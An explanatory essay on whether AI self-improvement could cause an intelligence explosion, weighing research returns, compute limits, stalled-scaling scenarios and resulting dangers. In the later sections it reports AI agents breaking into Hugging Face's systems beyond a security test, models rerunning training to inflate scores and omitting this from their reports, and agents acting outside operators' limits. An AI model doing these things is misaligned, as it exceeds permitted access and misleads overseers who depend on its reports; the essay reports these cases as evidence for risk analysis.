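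Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation, in which the rate of progress is proportional to S^(1−β) × L^λ. Here L is research labour, λ is the gain from having more researchers at work at the same time, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. They define r as λ/β, so the threshold is still 1, but each doubling now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The simpler formula is the case where λ = 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that happens to cross 1 at the same point.)

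With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages from three fields of AI research, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is generous, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The standard theory that Ord describes caps λ at 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays at about 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes roughly 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so whether r is above 1 matters more than the value of λ.

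### How fast methods improve

Nobody can observe r directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If methods become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, r is 1. An estimate of r is therefore only as good as the estimate of algorithmic progress behind it, and these vary widely. The table shows figures from earlier studies, as cited in Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

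| What researchers measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance, 231 language models, 2012–2023 | About 2.7-fold |
| Pretraining efficiency in small training runs | 1.5-fold |
| Pretraining efficiency in the largest training runs | 2.5-fold |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold |
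| Training compute needed for a given capability, from software alone | About 6.3-fold |
| Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold |

Kaplan has claimed that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so algorithms would have to improve faster than that to dominate. Only the two highest estimates in the table fit Kaplan's claim. Even if Kaplan is right, algorithms might not have improved as quickly with fewer chips, because companies used their growing stock of chips to find and test the improvements.

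The word "algorithmic" may also mislead. The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few methods that work better at larger scale.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The third field's interval is 0.38 to 2.71. Language models are the most relevant field and the only one whose interval lies wholly above 1.

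Other estimates are similarly spread out. In an earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli also lists a computer chess study with a central estimate of 0.83, at which progress would fade.

The true value of r may be lower than 1.89. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some of the gains they credit to research may have needed that growth. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

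But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining and better tools for models to use, which would raise r. They treat a better model as equivalent to some number of extra researchers, which undervalues improvements in ability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is crude, and the error could go in either direction. Chan and colleagues think the evidence favours acceleration after full automation, but that it is limited and the uncertainty is substantial, which seems fair.

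### A fixed stock of chips

The calculation so far treats research as labour alone, but a better method doesn't give AI researchers any more chips for their experiments. Cotra's and Greenblatt's formulas both have the form

research effort = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

where a is between 0 and 1. If compute is fixed, doubling labour multiplies effort by only 2^a. Each doubling of software still takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long. The loop accelerates only if a is greater than 1/r, or in other words if a × r is greater than 1.

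This condition is much harder to meet. If r is 1.9 and a is 0.5, as Cotra assumed for a, then a × r is 0.95 and progress fades. With Greenblatt's value of 0.55 for a, the product is 1.045 and progress accelerates. If r is only 1.2, a has to be above 0.83 for progress to accelerate.

Close to the threshold, though, a fading loop and an accelerating one differ little for a long time. With r = 1.9 and a = 0.5, each doubling of software effectiveness takes only about 2% longer than the last. After ten doublings, software is a thousand times as effective and progress has slowed by just a sixth, so a loop that technically fades could still improve AI greatly.

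Whether to multiply r by a depends on what r includes. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant. An estimate that isolated labour would already include the limit from compute, so multiplying it by a would count that limit twice. But in the historical data, labour and compute grew together. If they grew at the same rate, the measured r is the return to both, and a × r is the right test. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining the return on all research inputs combined.

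### Experiments that grow with the largest models

The formula with a is also fairly favourable to the loop, because it assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. At a = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour with the same chips always gives ten times as much effort. But if each chip can use only a limited amount of labour, as a lorry needs only one driver, extra labour adds nothing once every chip is in use. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far labour and chips can replace each other in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

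Whether the self-improvement loop needs ever more compute depends largely on how large a useful experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient methods don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also make the next leading model effectively larger, so experiments must grow to match it.

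Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. This shows that experiments are valuable, but not that they must use ever more compute. Researchers can already predict some features of large training runs from very small ones, and AI researchers could look for better ways to do so. Some useful ideas may need no experiments.

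Companies could learn more by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Methods that work only at scale

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of the models a company can train, and some methods help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

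If that remainder were the only part that could continue on fixed chips, methods would improve by about 9% a year. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 0.1, far too low for any acceleration. This is an extreme reading, because the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

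Cunningham and colleagues give an equally extreme model of how such a limit could work. In it, capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either the quality of the methods (A) or T, whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving A further does nothing until T grows.

They also offer a good reason to doubt that the past is a guide here. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. A company with no prospect of more chips would look for methods that make better use of the chips it has, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how productive that search would be. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, treats the pattern as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor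 guide to future progress. Forethought adds that the pattern could support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### Data and time

More chips wouldn't remove every limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly gotten around this limit through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The same approach suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It is harder to use in biology, which often requires slow and costly tests in the real world.

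Cunningham and colleagues describe the possible result as a narrow acceleration. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI, so methods could improve faster and faster while broader abilities lagged behind for lack of data.

Time is a harder limit to overcome because a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues' calculation ends with progress ten times faster than today, which means software doubles in effectiveness about every two weeks. If every gain required a new three-month run, each model would have to be roughly a hundred times as effective as the last to keep up that pace. The pace is more plausible if companies can keep improving a model after pretraining, or if better methods shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues suggest both but say it is unclear how far either can go.

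Ord shows mathematically why the length of the cycle matters. In a model where progress is continuous, improvement can become infinitely fast by a certain date. Real loops move in steps, and if each step takes some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any date. Suppose that software doubles every cycle and no cycle can be shorter than three months. Progress may speed up until cycles reach that minimum, but then it stays at sixteenfold a year, which would still be extraordinary. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which progress accelerates, settles at a fast but steady pace, and eventually plateaus.

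*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a related limit using a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If it is 2 and a cycle takes six months, that effect can at most double every six months, however much research the company does. In the paper's basic model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. In practice, more compute could raise it, for example by getting more of an AI's discoveries into its successor.

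The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 as a particular approach to AI runs out of room for improvement. In the paper's simulation, progress from the capability level it labels artificial general intelligence to the one it labels superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, but under three years if the loop amplifies itself for a while and then fades. The inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so the simulation shows only that a temporary acceleration can matter a great deal.

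### Tasks that resist automation

The formulas above assume full automation. Before that point, a few tasks that only people can do may hold up everything else. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45%, and making it free would cut it by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve becomes the main cost.

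Tadepalli models the problem by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, which is not how people normally use the word.

A software intelligence explosion needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the company has to divide the same computing power among more of them. The older models leave this out because they treat all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that they imply some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's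 first GPT models.

In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first gains cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that more copies of the same model can't always replace a better one.

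Tadepalli calculates a version of r for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The capability figure uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Because growing compute drove part of the trend, Tadepalli counts only the 46% that an earlier study attributed to better methods. Even with that deduction, capability seems to grow fast enough to sustain the loop.

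Efficiency is the more likely obstacle and was the lower of the two figures in 80% of the simulations. The result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments and training, which are the two most disputed limits. It therefore can't show that an explosion would happen despite these limits, but it does show that the outcome is uncertain even without them.

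### What the past year shows

Cunningham and colleagues test the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that research has a return of 1, and use past models to estimate the effect of better methods on the index. On those figures, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raises total research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

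The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the spring, the gain is about 9% per point. Even that is probably too high, because staff may have overestimated their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent, 9% more labour per point gives about 5% more research effort.

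The 15% is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. But effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. This is why Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

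METR's report on Anthropic came out after that calculation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks what we can learn from it about each of three stages in the loop.

In the first stage, a higher ECI score leads to more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's report shows that this link is much stronger than expected. AI labour at Anthropic seems to have grown very quickly while scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

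A shortage of chips would matter in the second stage, where more labour leads to more total research effort. Davidson changes position only slightly here. A doubling of the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. But Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, in which compute eventually limits progress to several times today's pace. A company that will hit a limit at five times today's pace can look just like one with no limit when both are at twice today's pace. The report also can't show whether methods would keep improving without larger training runs.

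In a version published six days earlier, Davidson said that the doubling ruled out strong bottleneck views. The later wording, that the doubling counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, is better because METR's finding about training compute doesn't show how much extra compute Anthropic gave to experiments.

In the third stage, more research effort raises the ECI score. Some of the recent acceleration probably came from progress becoming easier, which suggests that each unit of effort achieves a little more than Davidson had thought. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration need another explanation for it, so they should make the largest upward revision to this estimate, unless hiring or extra compute for experiments explains the acceleration.

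Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way". Stages one and two together correspond to the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues say must reach 15%. METR's report is a reason to raise the estimate of that quantity, but doesn't show by how much, or whether the gain would last on a fixed stock of chips.

### Where the loop depends on scaling

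AI can speed up AI research without ever-larger training runs. In an earlier version, Davidson estimates that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if it then stopped accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, labour has to make up for the missing compute well enough to keep a × r above 1, and researchers have to keep finding methods that work without larger models. The evidence doesn't settle whether either condition holds.

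A loop that falls short of the threshold can still multiply the effect of new chips. With r = 1.2 and a = 0.5, for example, progress fades if the chip stock is fixed. But if the company doubles its chips and software doubles three times, the AI workforce grows 16-fold, because there are twice as many chips and each does eight times as much research. Total effort grows by the square root of 16 × 2, or about 5.7 times, which is just enough to produce the three software doublings. As long as the chip stock keeps doubling at a regular rate, software can keep doubling three times as often. When the chip stock stops growing, progress gradually slows.

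In practice the stock of chips is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI can bring in revenue or investment to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a further feedback loop, and show that it can push total progress past the threshold when research alone would fall short. This loop would be slower than the software loop, since companies have to build data centres and chip factories, and it could run into shortages of power or capital. Self-improvement that depended on it would require continued scaling of compute.

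## Ways scaling could stop short, and the dangers that would remain

A company that needs ever more chips to keep a self-improvement loop going may fail to get them. Even if it gets them, today's methods might never produce an AI that can do research alone. People who predict that "scaling will stall" may mean any of four things:

- All of AI's abilities level off.
- Most abilities keep rising, but a necessary one, such as research taste, never comes.
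- Companies run out of chips, power, data or money.
- AI keeps improving, but the best models cost too much to use.

AI would still speed up human research in all four cases, though by very different amounts.

### All abilities level off

Growth that looks exponential can be the first half of an S-curve, which later bends and flattens. Anthropic accepts that AI may be close to such a bend. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI now describes scaling as hitting limits.

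Most current measurements suggest that AI progress is not slowing down. OpenAI's pretraining figures and METR's assessment of Anthropic both show faster progress in 2026. Improvements in pretraining loss have also come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure is rough because another Claude graded the sessions and the mix of tasks changes over time.

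There is less current evidence for a general levelling-off than for any of the other three possibilities, but the evidence doesn't rule one out, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it bends.

If AI abilities froze today, researchers would still have tools that write code and run experiments quickly, which would help them look for different methods. The speed-up would grow for a while as more researchers learned to use the tools well, then level off.

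### One necessary ability never comes

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects large language models to fall short in this way, and used to say that they would "plateau". In June 2026 he called that a poor choice of word and used chess engines to explain why. The 2026 engine Stockfish 18 easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, but they aren't going to take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, they would stay at 50% however much their chess improved.

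Byrnes's corrected claim is that language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that they can't transform the world without the missing abilities. Rising benchmark scores don't refute this unless the benchmarks test those abilities. Byrnes has kept most of the technical reasons private, for fear of helping someone build more powerful AI sooner, so outsiders have to judge the claim by how the models perform.

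*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Some of its evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents failed to answer two unpublished research questions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents began with ideas much like those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers found fault with every draft over dozens of rounds, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

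A second model running in different software made nearly all the same mistakes. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 are too low for a modest bias to explain. The failures also suggest that research taste consists of several abilities, because these agents could think of a sensible direction but couldn't tell when a result was good enough or when to start again.

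Carrying out an idea can be hard too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of invention, in which even a model that had the text of the human researchers' paper failed to match their results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in everyday work. It compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with the length predicted from their benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The task length measured at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October, although four months is a short period.

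Some evidence points the other way. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that chose its own idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. That review is easy to pass, since the workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that only one of the system's three papers scored high enough to pass. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with help from AI.

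The gap between models' abilities on checkable and open-ended work was large in mid-2026. It is much less clear whether the gap is permanent, because it can widen even while both abilities improve, if one improves faster.

Even a permanent gap would leave room for a large speed-up. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people had to do 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go 20 times faster. At 10%, it would go 10 times faster. The sceptical essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same 95% and 5% split to argue, correctly, that the human part limits the speed, but a limit of 20 times is very high. The real limit would be lower, because people would have far more results to judge and experiments would still take chips and time.

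### Chips, power, data or money run out

A shortage could stop progress even if the methods still worked. Anthropic lists the pace of chip manufacturing, the expansion of electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits. It also can't rule out a sudden cut in the supply of chips or electricity.

Scaling could stop short because the money runs out. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that companies eventually have to earn back what they spend on training. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warns that a company could go bankrupt if it buys enough compute for its business to grow tenfold in a year and then grows only fivefold. According to Constantin, the Stanford study concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". It also found that the chipmaker Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of the rise in US share prices in 2025, so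 a loss of confidence in AI spending would hurt many investors at once.

Investors are still paying for scaling. Chan and colleagues report that the leading companies are investing a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This is evidence against a shortage of money today, but it also raises the amount that AI will have to earn. Scaling must eventually reach some resource limit. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a training run in five years would use about 1,000 to 3,000 times as much compute as one today.

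In a chip shortage, AI systems doing research would compete with training runs and paying customers for the same chips. They could keep looking for more efficient methods, and self-improvement can go on producing large gains for years even if each round yields less than the last. A sudden loss of chips would be worse, because a company would lose both AI researchers and the means to test their ideas. A shortage of data would hold AI back more in fields such as biology than in coding.

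### The best models cost too much to use

More compute can keep raising scores and still be poor value. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show this on a competition mathematics test. Giving the model about 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%, but the company would have to pay for the extra compute every time someone used the model. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning is a one-off cost, but it raised the score only from about a third to two-thirds.

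Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it made up a tiny part of the cost of training. Once a company spends as much on it as on pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Running costs could also become a barrier. The median OpenAI researcher already uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, and the same work would cost $72,000 a day with a model that was 30 times as expensive to run.

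Falling prices are the best reason to think such a barrier would not last. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a model 30 times too expensive would become affordable in about 19 months. But better chips account for part of the fall, so a chip shortage could slow it.

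High prices would probably hold back AI research less than most other work. A single improvement in efficiency lowers the cost of everything an AI company runs, so the company might use a model for its own research even if it couldn't sell that model at a profit. University researchers with small budgets would get much less help.

### Anthropic's three futures

In Anthropic's account of what might happen next, the amount of time that society gets depends on which of three futures comes about.

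- **The trend stalls.** AI stays near its present level but spreads through the economy, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.
- **Gains compound under human direction.** AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government could use the same efficiency to watch its whole population.
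- **AI improves itself fully.** AI systems build their successors, and available compute sets the pace unless they find more efficient methods. People move mainly to overseeing and checking the work.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, think a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. AI would change faster in the other two futures, leaving far less time to prepare. They consider a stall unlikely and think the evidence points towards compounding gains under human direction.

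Favaro and Clark list a lack of research taste as a possible cause of a stall, but they also expect research to keep accelerating even if AI lacks it. If they are right, a sceptic who expects AI to lack taste should predict compounding gains under human direction, one of the two futures that worry them more than a stall does. Society would clearly gain extra time only if all of AI's abilities levelled off or there were a severe shortage.

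Kapoor and colleagues think that society will have more time than the pace of AI progress suggests. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They reject the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They want to reform existing institutions rather than protect them from change, and to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defence. Two of them set out an earlier version of this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

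The argument that slow institutions will delay AI's effects is strong for benefits that depend on hospitals, regulators or employers. It is weaker for harms, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a computer doesn't need an institution to change first. Institutions can even make such harms worse if they are slow to repair what the criminal attacks.

### Dangers sorted by the progress they need

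The table groups the main dangers by how much further AI would have to advance before they became serious. The boundaries are rough, since some dangers in the middle group already exist in milder forms.

| Progress needed | Danger | If current methods stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them | Remains until people fix the flaws |
| None | AI agents act outside the limits that their operators set | Remains wherever companies use such agents |
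| Further progress | AI gives attackers much stronger help with biological weapons | Arises unless AI's skill in biology also stops rising |
| Further progress | Governments watch whole populations and tailor propaganda to each person | Grows as AI becomes cheaper and more widely used |
| Further progress | AI replaces workers faster than they can find new jobs | Slower, but today's AI could still replace some workers |
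| Further progress | AI systems keep running outside their operators' control | Less likely, depending on which abilities stall |
| An accelerating loop | Years of AI progress arrive within months | Does not arise unless progress restarts |
| An accelerating loop | People can't oversee a rapid series of new models | Does not arise in this form |
| An accelerating loop | A small lead in AI becomes overwhelming power | Less likely, since rivals have time to catch up |

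A general levelling-off in capabilities would remove much more of the danger than a lack of research taste alone. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, so models could keep getting better at it even if they never learned to choose good research questions. High running costs would keep the most capable models from ordinary criminals but not from wealthy states.

How long a stall would last depends on its cause. A chip shortage would end when factories caught up with demand. A stall caused by a lack of research taste might end if someone found a new method, but nobody knows how long that would take or how safe the method would be.

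### Dangers that exist today

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how much effect an existing model can have, even without further AI progress. Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. The partners found at least ten thousand serious flaws in their own systems. The model also reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be serious in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated, so it often overestimated severity but seldom reported a flaw that wasn't real.

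Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Few were fixed partly because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. One flaw, since fixed, was in security software used on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine.

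The same ability helps defenders. Companies that could repair their own code used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. If AI stopped improving, defenders might eventually fix most of the flaws that models of this strength can find, but they would face a dangerous period first. Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview, and said none had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

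AI can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond the security test they had been given and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how AI could escape human control, but it happened without an intelligence explosion.

### What an intelligence explosion would add

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could make AI more dangerous.

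Faster AI progress would leave people less time to adapt. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and job losses that might have come years apart could arrive almost together. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence. Biology favours attackers more because, although AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A model highly skilled in biology might also arrive before good safeguards against its misuse. Outside reviews would go out of date much faster too. METR took sixteen weeks to publish its review of Anthropic's July models, and at ten times today's pace, AI would make as much progress in that time as it now makes in about three years.

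Human oversight weakens as people do less of the research, because they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them. Companies can't yet rely on AI to oversee other AI, and recent models have become harder to oversee. A model could also corrupt its successors, and Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

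**Eroded checks on power.** Governments, companies and courts can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. People with secret access to the best models could use them to sway important officials. A government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate, so soldiers and civil servants would have less power to refuse an unlawful order.

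Chan and colleagues also give reasons why these harms might be smaller than they fear. AI could far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it did so in general, which would give society more time to respond. The gap between checkable and open-ended work makes this plausible. Even an AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. These delays offer less protection against cyberattacks and persuasion, which don't require manufacturing.

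Chan and colleagues add that the spread of AI to many countries and companies could preserve the balance of power. But it would also give more people the means to cause harm.

Their most important reply is that AI could speed up safety research too. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the advances that help companies build better models also help them monitor and control those models. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, because customers don't want agents that cheat or do things nobody asked for.

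The argument works only if people can trust what AIs report about their research. Owen and Bye found that both models in their main test repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. One mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and the other left them out. If an AI exaggerates how much it has improved a model's performance, its developers will probably notice when they use the new method, but they may not find out that it exaggerated a model's safety until the model does something harmful. People would therefore have to check AI's safety research with particular care, which could take longer than the research that makes models more capable.

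Self-improvement would make several of the dangers in the table more severe, because people would have less time to notice faults, faulty models would be more capable, and a leading company or country could pull further ahead. But most of them have other sources. Software already has flaws, criminals and governments already have reasons to misuse AI, and agents have already acted outside their limits. Without an accelerating loop, people would have more time to improve their defences against all of these, but the flaws and the unreliable agents would remain.

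## The argument that a need for new methods makes concern premature

If today's methods stop short of full recursive self-improvement, people gain time, and some commentators conclude that the worst dangers of AI aren't worth worrying about yet. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI can be gravely dangerous only if it can do all the research that people do.
2. Language models will never be able to do that, however far companies scale them.
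3. The method that replaces them is a long way off.
4. A danger that is a long way off need not concern anyone now.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The first is false of AI danger in general, since a model that can't do research alone can still find software flaws faster than people fix them. It is more plausible for the dangers of an accelerating loop, but it may be too strict even there. Running more copies of a model doesn't make the model more intelligent, but *From AGI to ASI* suggests that the copies could staff large organisations that are much more capable than any one of them.

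### Who accepts which premise

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, is also one of the best-known critics of language models. In 2023 he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. These models are meant to understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next.

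LeCun is vaguer about timing. In 2024 he said that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". A wait of only a few years would be no reason for calm. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That exception is important because AI research consists largely of those two activities.

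Part of LeCun's confidence doesn't depend on timing. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain AI agents. If engineers can always contain AI, concern is mistaken no matter how far off the next method is.

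The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks that language models are not enough, and wants to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a Turkish news report, he predicted in December 2026 that nobody would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. But he doesn't conclude that safety can wait, and argues in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

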